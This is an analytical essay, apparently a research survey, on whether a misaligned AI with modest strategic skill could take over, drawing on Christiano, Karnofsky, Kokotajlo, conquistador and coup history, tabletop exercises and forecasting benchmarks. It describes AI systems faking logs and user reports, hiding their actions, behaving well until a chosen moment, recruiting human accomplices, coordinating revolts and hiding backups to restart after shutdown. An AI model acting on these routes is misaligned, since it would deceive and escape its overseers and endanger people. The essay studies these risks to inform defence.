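More recent figures differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours to imagine, as an illustration, one to five companies each running a million copies of each of its one to three smartest AIs. That makes between 1 million and 15 million copies, at most a twentieth of the 300 million. Dwarkesh Patel, introducing an August 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, asked as a topic for debate whether the world would have tens of billions of superintelligences within a year or so of the first human-level AI. Neither man was presenting a calculation. But even the lowest figure, a million skilled workers who never sleep, is larger than most national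 armies.

Karnofsky gave his AIs human-like planning ability, so his argument is that AIs need not be better strategists than humans. It doesn't follow that a crowd of poor strategists would win. Whether numbers can make up for poor judgment depends on whether the copies make different mistakes. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of correctly answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain minister would take a bribe. If 101 copies make their errors independently and vote, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they had the same training and read the same documents, they may all make the same error, and the vote is then right only 60% of the time. Kokotajlo made a similar point when he counted millions of copies as "basically 10 minds", though he was worried about whose values would govern the world. One team of forecasting bots got a weak score despite being large.

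Having many copies helps much more when they can divide the work and only one needs to succeed. If a thousand copies each look for a way into a different computer network, and each has a 1% chance, at least one will almost certainly get in. The copies can't divide up the decision of when to start a coup this way.

### Speed

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Problem* that computers usually end up doing an automated task much faster and on a much larger scale than people do. Suppose an AI works fifty times faster than the people who oppose it. If a committee takes a week to agree on a response, the AI has the equivalent of almost a year to prepare for it.

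Speed gives a poor strategist more time to think, but it helps even more by reducing the need for foresight. Someone who reacts quickly can wait to see what an opponent does and respond before it takes effect, instead of having to predict it a month ahead. Speed therefore turns some long-range problems into a series of short-range ones, which AI systems get far more practice at solving.

An AI's abilities can also improve faster than its opponents update their estimates. Bensinger and colleagues note that within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A defender who relied on a measurement from the start of that year would have underestimated the programs by the end of it.

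Speed gives much less advantage when the AI has to wait for something it can't hurry. If a fraction f of a plan's time goes on work that the AI can do s times faster, and the rest goes on waiting, the whole plan speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If s is 50, a plan that is half waiting goes about twice as fast, and one that is a tenth waiting goes about 8.5 times as fast. Breaking into a network can be almost entirely computer work, while growing a bacterial culture, building a factory or getting an answer from an accomplice who is asleep is mostly waiting. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, he thinks that once human-level AI exists in data centres, a lack of physical bodies and infrastructure will be the main limit on its influence on the world.

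The defenders would have fast AI too, as Barak and Edelman stressed, but the same formula applies to them. If a human official has to approve each countermeasure, the defence spends most of its time waiting. The defenders can remove this delay by letting their AI act alone, but then they have to trust it. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) expects them to do so eventually. He thinks AI systems will do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and even most law enforcement and fighting, because conflicts move quickly and one side often complicates them on purpose. He expects this in good futures as well as bad ones. In the bad ones, the defenders' AI systems have the same fault as the systems they are defending against.

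### Technical skill in place of strategy

Patel imagined testing an AI's strategic skill by putting it into 1940s Texas politics to see whether it could outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson. He doubted developers could tell whether a new model had acquired this skill, because they would have no way to test for it. Greenblatt, his guest, expected skills learned from training on a wide variety of tasks to transfer a good deal, and thought developers could at least see how a model managed over a few days in unfamiliar situations.

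He also argued that AIs might not need the skill. If they were extremely good at designing chips and robots, building factories and doing AI research, they could transform the world while remaining mediocre politicians. Patel compared this to someone arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships, the telegraph and the Maxim gun, who would have little need to be good at parliamentary intrigue.

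A human conspirator who wants to enter a building may have to befriend a guard, guess what he wants and hope he keeps quiet. An AI that can open the electronic lock doesn't need to understand the guard, and it finds out at once whether its method works. Karnofsky thought security holes were widespread enough for reasonably competent people to find many of them, and AI models did break into real companies' systems in 2026. He suggested that AIs inside a company's servers could make it look as if they were earning profits for the company while they worked on something else. Christiano gives the example of an AI that replaces the program that engineers use to log in to a machine, so that they can't easily find out what happened there. An AI that can hide its actions like this has less need to predict how people will react, because they may never learn what it did.

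An AI that is a poor strategist but an excellent AI researcher might build a better strategist, although it would face Patel's problem of how to test one, and the new system might not share its aims. Greenblatt's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031 and beat all humans at every job, including Texas politics, in about 2033. But once he saw the first happen, he would expect the second probably within a year, so in his view AIs might be excellent at engineering but mediocre at politics for only a short time.

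The steamship comparison leaves out who would build the ship. Like Grace's Stone Age genius, the visitor would depend on what other people could build, and would have to do a lot of persuading to get their help. A misaligned AI would likewise run on computers that humans own, power and can switch off. Karnofsky considered this objection and thought it should offer little comfort. He wrote that AIs could recruit people through deception, threats or promises, and that these recruits could rent property and servers in their own names. The authorities would find such an "AI headquarters" hard to detect, since on paper it would belong to a human.

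This answer requires much of the strategic skill that the AI supposedly didn't need, because the AI would have to keep its accomplices quiet for months. Karnofsky's other answer is better. He expects humans to do most of the work themselves by putting AIs in charge of company decisions, factories, robots and perhaps military drones, because humans benefit from doing so. A misaligned AI wouldn't have to plan any of this. It would only have to behave well until the right moment to stop. Waiting takes little strategic skill, but choosing the moment takes a good deal more.

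### Cheating without a common plan

In his 2022 comment, Christiano described a route to disaster in which the AI does not start out plotting. A company uses an AI to write software. The AI has learned a great deal about programming, servers and users from quick feedback, but it understands the business as a whole no better than a person does, and perhaps worse. The company can judge the AI's work by reading the code and asking for explanations, or by running the code and checking results such as error logs and users' reactions in the first hour. Running the code is extremely useful, particularly when the AI knows more than the people judging its work, so companies that do it tend to get better software.

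But it also rewards code that makes the results look better than they are. The AI can, for instance, alter the logs or fake users' reports. It needs only its short-range skills for this, and thousands of AIs in other companies could be doing this at once without communicating.

Suppose the company discovers some of the tampering weeks later and trains the AI not to do it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn not to tamper in any way that people later discover. Both lessons produce the same good behaviour in every case the company knows about, so its training can't distinguish between them. If the company then starts looking for problems over months, it may favour systems that conceal things for months. Selection alone could have this effect. If 95% of systems cheat at the first opportunity and 5% have long-term goals and hold back, removing the ones that cheat leaves the 5%. Christiano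 "wildly" guessed a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

This possibility would weaken the optimistic argument's third premise, that AI systems get little feedback on long plans. A developer that keeps punishing the deceptions it discovers gives feedback on one strategic skill, concealment, over longer and longer horizons.

A critic in the same discussion replied that cheating would hurt the company that employed the AI. The critic argued that companies try hard to avoid dishonest staff and false accounts, and that some of the tampering would surely be discovered. Christiano agreed, and thought it would probably cost the companies money. But he feared that they would train away each visible problem as it arose, because this is quick, and leave the underlying cause alone. Greenblatt has seen cheating spread on a small scale.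 He had groups of AIs work on machine-learning projects with clear instructions not to cheat. Sometimes one of them produced something that didn't really do what he had asked, and the others built on it.

A thousand falsified reports would leave people badly informed about what their AIs are doing, but that isn't a takeover, because people would still own the machines and could turn them off. An AI that wants only a high score could also stop once it had tampered with the score. Greenblatt replied that developers would block the easy ways of tampering with the score, and might end up selecting for AIs that pursue longer-term plans. He added that if taking over were very easy, an AI might do it anyway to keep its options open. That last point has little bearing on an AI for which takeover is still hard.

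Scattered cheating would become a takeover only if many systems turned on humans at about the same time. Christiano's 2023 talk compares this to a revolt. While humans are in control, an AI that rebels alone can expect other AIs to stop it, so it behaves. If it expects the others to rebel, it has no reason to hold back. Both situations are stable, so something has to push the world from one to the other. That could be a war, which would give cover for strange events and make it harder for people to intervene, or a few early failures that persuade more systems to join in.

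A toy example shows how unpredictable this would be. Imagine a hundred AIs, of which the first rebels regardless, the second joins once it sees one other rebel, the third once it sees two, and so on. All hundred rebel. But if the second AI is slightly more cautious and also waits for two, only the first rebels. An AI that wanted to start a revolt would have to guess how cautious all the others were, with one chance to get it right, so a bad strategist would often pick the wrong moment. However, a revolt could also begin by accident, without any AI having judged the moment.

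It is also unclear why the AIs would cooperate. Karnofsky argues that rival companies' AIs won't keep one another in check if they are willing to coordinate against humans. That is true, but whether they would be willing is the point in dispute. Copies of one model are the most likely to cooperate, since they would probably have similar aims. Christiano thought in 2023 that humanity would probably be all right even if every system trained by deep learning, the method behind nearly all modern AI, turned against humans at the same time. He worried about a later time, when AIs ran much more of the world.

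### A plan with twenty steps

If a plan has twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and any failure ends it, the plan works only 36% of the time. Suppose instead that only one failure in ten ends the plan, and the planner can retry the step after any other failure. Each attempt then has a 95% chance of success, a 4.5% chance of leading to a retry and a 0.5% chance of ending the plan. The chance of eventually completing the step is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.005), or about 99.5%, so the whole plan succeeds about 90% of the time.

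The same calculation for a worse planner, who fails one attempt in five, is more surprising:

| Chance of success at each attempt | Every failure is fatal | Half of failures are fatal | One failure in ten is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 90% |
| 80% | 1% | 9% | 61% |

The bad planner with room for error succeeds more often (61%) than the good planner without it (36%). This is perhaps the best argument that modest skill could be enough, so the optimist needs to know how many steps in a takeover allow a second try.

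Many of the technical steps allow another attempt after a failure. An AI that fails to find a flaw in one server can try the next, an experiment that doesn't work can be followed by another, and a trading strategy that loses a little money does no lasting harm. If one company refuses to rent out its servers, another may agree. AI systems also get plentiful feedback on most of these steps.

Failure is much harder to recover from when a step reveals the AI's intentions. If an AI tries to recruit an engineer and she reports it, it can't approach the next engineer as though nothing had happened. It would have the same problem after openly trying to seize weapons or to stop people from switching it off. Hacking falls somewhere in between, since a failed attempt may go unnoticed or may cause the defenders to search every machine they have. Copies make getting caught worse in one respect, because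 a developer that catches one copy of an AI can shut down all the copies the developer controls, whereas human conspirators may escape when the police catch one of them.

A single step that can't be retried can matter more than all the others. If nineteen steps are like those in the 90% example and the last is a one-shot decision with a 50% chance of success, the plan succeeds about 45% of the time. The bad planner who completes all twenty steps will also have had, on average, between four and five failed attempts along the way. If each of these seemingly harmless failures makes the defenders more alert, later failures are more likely to be fatal, and the planner moves towards the left of the table. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but an AI that misjudges people in one step will probably misjudge them in the next.

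### Christiano's forecasts in 2026

By September 2026, Christiano thought the danger was much closer, and he gave two main reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). The first was that AI might soon take over AI research. OpenAI had predicted this could happen within 18 months, and his own guess ranged from several months to several years. Better AIs would then do better research, which would produce still better AIs. He thought six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The second reason was that companies were training AI agents to maximize reward. People had long thought this might lead AIs to seek power and hide what they had done, and he wrote that recent incidents suggested the problem was more than theoretical.

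He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a model. In November he used stronger language. In a transcript published in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the one-year risk of takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. In a Toronto lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

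These figures are closer than they look. The coin flip applies only if nobody slows down, while the 15% also allows for the chance that somebody will. The one-year figure of 4% is nearer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms, so his view may have changed only a little between September and November. Press accounts were less precise. Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, presents a rough comparison as an estimate. A subheading in Wells's article refers to AI probably killing most of us, but in the passage Wells quotes, Christiano said it was reasonably likely that *many* people would die if a takeover happened. The "maybe a 1/3 chance" within a year if the industry doesn't slow down was for the arrival of superintelligence, not takeover.

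None of these numbers measures how likely a mediocre strategist is to take over. Christiano was talking about AIs "much better than humans at almost everything", and he told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans very little chance of controlling it. He changed his mind partly, according to Constantin, because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. AI systems get some of their clearest feedback in mathematics, so these results are good evidence that AI could automate the more checkable parts of AI research, but much weaker evidence that the systems produced by that research would know when to start a revolt.

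## History and crisis exercises: attackers and defenders in unfamiliar conflicts

Nobody has seen an AI attempt a takeover, but people have often attacked far stronger opponents in places they barely understood. If these novices often won, weak feedback is less of a handicap than the optimist hopes. The defenders' experience also matters, because humans have no practice fighting an AI.

### Three conquerors

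In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo argued that an AI would not need godlike technology or limitless cunning to take over, since three Europeans had overpowered much larger states without either, all within a few years of one another.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. Kokotajlo says Cortés knew very little about the empire. He did know something about conquest, because he had lived in the Caribbean for fifteen years and helped to conquer Cuba. On the way he acquired two interpreters, a shipwrecked Spaniard who spoke Maya and an enslaved woman, Malintzin, who spoke both Maya and the Aztecs' language. He took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, then left to fight a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. While he was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city revolted.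 The Spaniards fled by night and lost hundreds of men.

Cortés would probably have been finished if Tlaxcala, a city-state at war with the Aztecs, had not taken in the survivors. Ten months later he attacked Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. Even by the lower estimate of allies, Spaniards made up little more than 1% of his army.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, having turned back on two earlier expeditions along that coast. The empire was larger than the Aztecs' but was suffering from civil war and an epidemic. Emperor Atahualpa, who had just defeated his brother, agreed to a meeting, where Pizarro ambushed him and took him hostage. Pizarro later killed him and ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca. The Spaniards treated Manco so badly that he escaped and rebelled. His army wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements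 but failed to retake the capital. Pizarro also quarrelled with his fellow conquerors, and supporters of a rival murdered him in 1541.

Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. He captured Goa in 1510, lost it within months and had to capture it again. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. Kokotajlo is therefore too generous in saying that Afonso completed the plan by 1513.

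All three men made serious mistakes but survived them and won. Kokotajlo thinks technology helped but does not fully explain their success. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and good training would have conquered Mexico. He attributes the rest to better strategy and diplomacy, which he traces to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for a century.

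The historian Matthew Restall supports part of this in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), arguing that Cortés was less exceptional than his legend and that seizing a local ruler was routine for Spaniards by 1519. But if the conquerors were applying a practised method, they are poor evidence that a strategist without practice can win. Kokotajlo grants that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits, which the optimist doubts.

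Local allies are better evidence for the sufficiency reply. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for generations and knew the region's politics far better than Cortés did, so some of the cunning in the conquest was probably theirs. An attacker can apparently rely on the strategic skill of allies who have their own reasons to fight. Kokotajlo imagines a similar case in which a human faction with AI advisers defeats its rivals and the advisers end up as the real rulers. At first, such an AI would only have to be useful and seem controllable. It would need more skill once the faction started to wonder who was in charge.

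Readers of the essay objected that disease was the main reason the conquistadors won. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed the emperor who had led the resistance after the Spaniards fled. Kokotajlo answered that the epidemic also struck Cortés's allies, that it helped Cortés mainly by causing chaos, and that Afonso succeeded without it. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion. His answer explains how the Spaniards won better than it explains how they kept power. As he acknowledged, disease later reduced native populations until they could not compete with settlers. This matters for the comparison with AI because takeover means control that humans cannot reverse, which requires keeping power as well as winning it.

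The winners also wrote much of the record. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish authors presented an exploitative project as a just war and portrayed the native population as childlike. Cortés had a further reason to exaggerate his cleverness, because he was writing to a king whose governor he had disobeyed.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He points out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that the Portuguese had no second region like the Indian Ocean where they could have failed. This defence is fair if one counts only empires, but Spaniards attacked many other peoples in the same decades with similar weapons and methods. The numbers below are approximate.

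| Leader and target | Years | People at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán | 1517 | 110 | Maya warriors killed about half; the leader died of his wounds |
| Cortés, Aztec empire | 1519–21 | 500 | Conquest |
| Ponce de León, Florida | 1521 | 200 | Retreat; the leader died of his wounds |
| Ayllón, south-eastern coast of North America | 1526 | 600 | The colony collapsed; about 150 survived |
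| Narváez, Florida | 1528 | 300 | Four men reached Mexico eight years later |
| Pizarro, Inca empire | 1532–33 | 168 | Conquest |
| De Soto, south-eastern North America | 1539–43 | 600 | The leader died; about half survived and conquered nothing |

The leaders who failed were experienced. Pánfilo de Narváez had helped conquer Cuba and led the force sent to arrest Cortés. Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains at the capture of Atahualpa, and he used the same tactic, taking one chief after another hostage. This often got him food and porters. But no single ruler controlled the region, so he had to start again in every territory, and in 1540 a chief he was holding led him into an ambush.

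If thirty such expeditions each had a 10% chance of success, the expected number of successes would be three, and the chance of at least one would be about 96%. The winners would look highly skilled afterwards even if they had only been lucky. This weakens the conquests as evidence of skill, but a lucky conquest would have harmed the Aztecs as much as a skilled one. If many AIs made attempts, humans would have to defeat all of them.

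A poor strategist may also take over a country but be unable to keep it. In 1855 William Walker, an American journalist who had already failed at one invasion, landed in Nicaragua with about 60 men at the invitation of one side in a civil war. He became president a year later, but he made enemies of most of Central America and the shipping magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt, and he lost the country in 1857.

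Defenders who survived the first encounter often improved quickly. In southern Chile, the Mapuche leader Lautaro had worked as a servant to the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, and had seen how Spaniards used their horses. In 1553 his forces defeated and killed Valdivia, and the Mapuche kept most of their land until the 1880s. Pizarro captured Atahualpa on the afternoon they met, before Atahualpa had learned anything useful about him. The conquerors' experience seems to have mattered most in first encounters, when their opponents had none.

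### Coups by people who had never led one

Cortés attacked from outside, but an AI that already worked inside companies and ministries would be more like an officer planning a coup. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. Few officers get to lead more than one or two coups, and nobody can rehearse one with the real army. That almost half succeeded with so little chance to practice looks bad for the argument that weak feedback makes misaligned AI less dangerous.

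However, Powell and Thyne counted only open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite. They left out plots that the police uncovered or that the plotters abandoned for lack of support, and bad strategists were presumably behind many of these. If one plot collapsed early for every open attempt, the success rate would halve to about 25%. They also counted a coup as successful if the plotters held power for a week, a much lower standard than irreversible control.

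Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) helps explain how inexperienced plotters can win. Singh interviewed participants in coup attempts in Ghana and collected data on attempts around the world. He argues that most soldiers care less about who governs than about avoiding a fight with other soldiers and not ending up on the losing side. Each unit therefore tries to guess what the others will do. Even a small force can win by convincing the other units that it has already won, which is why plotters head for the radio station.

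Superior force can also fail. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. The evening news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank, and the hands of their acting president visibly shook at their press conference. The coup collapsed within three days.

An AI might have some advantages in a contest over expectations, because faking an announcement or blocking the other side's messages is largely technical work. But soldiers who join a rebel general expect to go on living much as before. Few would expect that under an AI, so it would probably need a human front. The AI would also have to judge what hundreds of officers believed about one another, with no earlier attempt to learn from.

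In Singh's data, coup attempts by the most senior commanders succeed about twice as often as those by the lowest ranks. A general can call a meeting and let everyone see who already supports him, whereas a sergeant has to start by capturing a building. Seniority can therefore make up for some lack of strategic skill. An AI system that runs only a customer helpline is in roughly the sergeant's position, but companies and governments keep giving AI systems more authority.

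### Attackers who overrate their chances

Dominic Johnson's *Overconfidence and War* (2004) studied crises from 1914 to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. He argued that leaders, like people in general, tend to overrate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects, and that this does the most harm where nobody can openly contradict them. In 1914, governments on both sides expected to win, so at least one side was wrong.

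Johnson and his colleagues also tested the idea in a laboratory. In *Overconfidence in wargames* (2006), about 200 volunteers played the leaders of imaginary countries in a dispute over diamonds. Before playing, they predicted how they would rank against the other players. On average they ranked themselves too high, and those who overrated themselves more were more likely to attack. Volunteers have much less to lose than heads of government, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real wars.

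Win rates alone don't measure overconfidence, because leaders rarely write down their probability of winning before they attack. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies won more than 90% of the wars they started, and other governments about 60%. They attribute part of the difference to democracies choosing their wars more carefully. But we can't tell from the 60% figure whether the other governments expected to win 60% of their wars or 95%.

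Attackers would tend to be overconfident even if leaders in general were not. Suppose many leaders each have a 40% chance of winning. Their estimates are right on average but vary, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and they attack only if they think their chance is at least 60%. About 9% of them attack. These attackers put their chance of winning at 67% on average, but they win only 40% of the time. The same selection would apply to AIs deciding whether to rebel, so those that rebelled would tend to be those that had overestimated their chances most.

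Overconfidence can help an attacker. In a model that Johnson and James Fowler published in 2011, it helps when the prize is large compared with the likely losses from a fight, because bold competitors claim things that more cautious ones leave alone. Cortés might have stayed in Cuba if he had estimated his chances correctly. Political scientists who treat war as a failure of bargaining also consider such errors one of its main causes. Defenders who face an overconfident opponent are therefore more likely to be attacked, although the attack is also more likely to fail.

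### Rehearsals against an enemy nobody has met

Atahualpa was an experienced commander with a large army nearby, but his experience did not help him understand 168 strangers. Modern governments have far more information than he did, but they too have practised mainly against familiar opponents. Several organisations have recently asked officials and experts to rehearse a crisis involving AI, and the results suggest how far existing skill applies to such a crisis.

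The most relevant exercise came from RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the two-hour exercise, in which players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories.

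Fifty people took part across the four runs. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

Players in every run first wanted to know whether China was involved. They thought a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would call for a show of strength around Taiwan, while a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They did not think the government could do both, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined its chance to respond correctly in the second. A misaligned AI would benefit from this confusion without having to plan it, because officials would naturally suspect the enemies they already knew.

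The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they did not know which machines they could shut down, or whether a large coordinated shutdown was possible. They wanted a way to counterattack, and their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, players realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks they would need to organise any of this.

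Nobody played the AI, and the designers decided in advance that it would spread across the world within a week. The exercise is therefore good evidence that the players lacked plans and tools, but no evidence of how easily an AI could reach that position or who would win afterwards. The players also had only two hours and no chance to prepare.

A simulation in Washington in April 2025 exposed a similar lack of plans. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants played American agencies and foreign governments dealing with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual", and doubted that anyone could write a manual that covered every case.

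European officials had trouble with a milder problem, in which the attackers were human criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports three exercises with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France, with fifteen to twenty people in each. The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and they had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. In the second half, a rival model appeared that anyone could download, and the officials lost most of the influence they had through the developer.

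RAND's Rich Girven has described such exercises as a way to put "structured feedback" into a largely speculative field. That feedback is mostly about human organisations. Officials may learn, for example, that none of them knows how to reach the owner of a power plant, and can fix that before a real crisis. They learn much less about how an AI would behave, because the designers invented its behaviour. Similarly, an AI that trains against simulated governments learns much less about how real governments would behave, because the simulated ones also behave as their designers imagined.

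Governments are holding crisis exercises more often. In October 2026, Japan's finance minister said the G7 countries planned drills on AI risks to the financial system, though officials had not set a date (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026).

### Stopping an AI that has already escaped

Preparedness studies add to what exercises show about decisions by examining what decision-makers could actually do. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology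 expects people to lose control gradually in most cases. That would give them more time to learn, but no obvious point at which to act.

The options for the worst case are poor. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three things the United States might do on its own if an AI had spread around the world and threatened human survival. The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion gives a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150. Ordinary buildings would protect many of the computers inside them, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

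Shutting down the internet would hamper the AI, but Vermeer doubts anyone could do it completely, and hospitals, banks and the people fighting the AI need the internet too. The third option is to release another AI to hunt the first one or compete with it for computing resources. This is speculative, and the second AI might also escape control. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably and that governments need to plan together before a crisis.

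He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would matter most before an AI had spread. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, covers the whole range. He lists five things an AI would need to operate worldwide, any of which humans can attack: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. He would start by monitoring closely and isolating particular systems, then shut down networks and computing centres, and cut off electricity and production only if the alternative was permanent loss of control. The last step could endanger billions of people, because food, water and medicine depend on the same infrastructure.

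Stopping an AI would not necessarily get rid of it. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that follows the news. When people relax their emergency measures, the program restarts the AI, which gets a second try and can learn from its first. He adds that getting access to so many devices would take long-term planning, as well as great skill at hacking or persuasion. An AI that planned badly would therefore be less likely to have this backup ready.

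Most of these studies look for gaps, so they are likely to find some. Gruetzemacher also argues that humans can close many of them without outwitting a superintelligence. A switch that somebody has to turn by hand works however clever the AI is, as long as the AI cannot persuade or replace the person who operates it. Backup food and power supplies would make officials more willing to order a shutdown, because people could survive it. An AI that knew about these preparations would have more trouble predicting whether a takeover would work.

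### Who is the worse novice?

The exercises mostly assumed away some large human advantages. Humans own the computers and power stations that an AI needs to run. The Aztecs had no such control over Cortés's men, who could retreat to Tlaxcala after a defeat. Governments also have courts, armies, auditors and intelligence agencies that have spent generations catching human spies, thieves and plotters. Much of this should carry over to AI, since a system seeking money, secrecy or accomplices would have to do many of the same things.

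Humans can also practise on the AI more easily than it can practise on them. A developer can put copies of a model into thousands of staged situations and see what they do, although a model that recognises the test may behave better. An AI cannot stage even one realistic trial coup against the United States to see how the generals react. It has read a great deal about people, but many officers who had done the same still failed in their coups. Other AIs can also help the defenders, if those AIs are trustworthy.

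Some of these advantages would shrink against a much faster opponent. The exercises suggest that officials would spend the first days working out what kind of enemy they faced, and Atahualpa had less than a day to do that. Neither humans nor AIs have experience of a conflict with each other. Humans probably have the better strategic position for now, mostly because of what they own and how they are organised. AI systems' results in war games against people are more direct evidence of who makes better moves.

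Mistakes also have different consequences for the two sides. If an AI is caught early, its developer can shut it down and retrain it, while the humans lose some money and a few weeks. A human mistake at that stage, such as dismissing a real warning, often leaves time for another warning. But humans cannot recover from a completed takeover, whereas other AIs will follow a failed attempt, and some of them may have read about it.

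If 100 separate attempts each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If people instead learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance, the overall chance never rises above about 2%. So a run of incompetent attackers makes humans much safer only if humans use the time to improve. The official responses to the AI break-ins of 2026 are an early indication of whether they will.

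Wrongly switching off an AI will also become more dangerous as companies and governments hand over more work to AI systems. Today they can switch off a suspicious model and apologise if they were wrong. Once AI systems run hospitals, power grids and much of the army, switching them off over a false alarm could kill people, so officials will want more evidence before they act. An AI's early mistakes will then be less likely to get it switched off.

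## Experiments: forecasting real events

Any plan that depends on other people requires forecasts of what they will do. A conspirator who plans to bribe a guard, for example, is predicting that the guard will take the money and keep quiet, and that nobody will change the rota before Friday. An AI that forecast events badly would therefore probably plan badly too. Forecasting is also one of the few parts of strategic skill that researchers can score, because they can eventually check whether the event happened.

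The usual measure is the *Brier score*, (f − o)², where f is the forecaster's probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is p, the average score for a forecast of f is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is smallest when forecasters state the true chance, so they have no reason to exaggerate. The second term comes from the event's unpredictability, which skill can't remove. Scores on easy questions therefore can't be compared directly with scores on hard ones.

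### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models only on questions about the future, so they can't pass by remembering the answers. A program releases a new set of questions every two weeks. *Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people have already bet on the outcome or estimated its probability. *Dataset questions* come from regularly updated statistics. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% in a month.

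In 2024 the researchers gave 200 of the questions to 500 members of the public and 39 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Each person answered at least some of them. The superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.096, about what a forecaster would get by always giving the correct answer a 69% chance. The public's scored 0.121. The best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when it could see the human crowd's forecasts on the market questions and 0.136 when it couldn't.

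The 2024 models did especially badly at forecasting combinations of two events. GPT-4o, the best of them, scored 0.130 (lower is better), against 0.076 for superforecasters, whose scores the researchers calculated by treating the events as independent. This weakness would matter to a planner, since most plans need several things to go right.

AI forecasting improved quickly after that. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, found on 464 questions that the best models had passed the human crowd but still trailed superforecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model's Brier score was 0.02 worse than superforecasters' and projected that the gap would close in late 2026.

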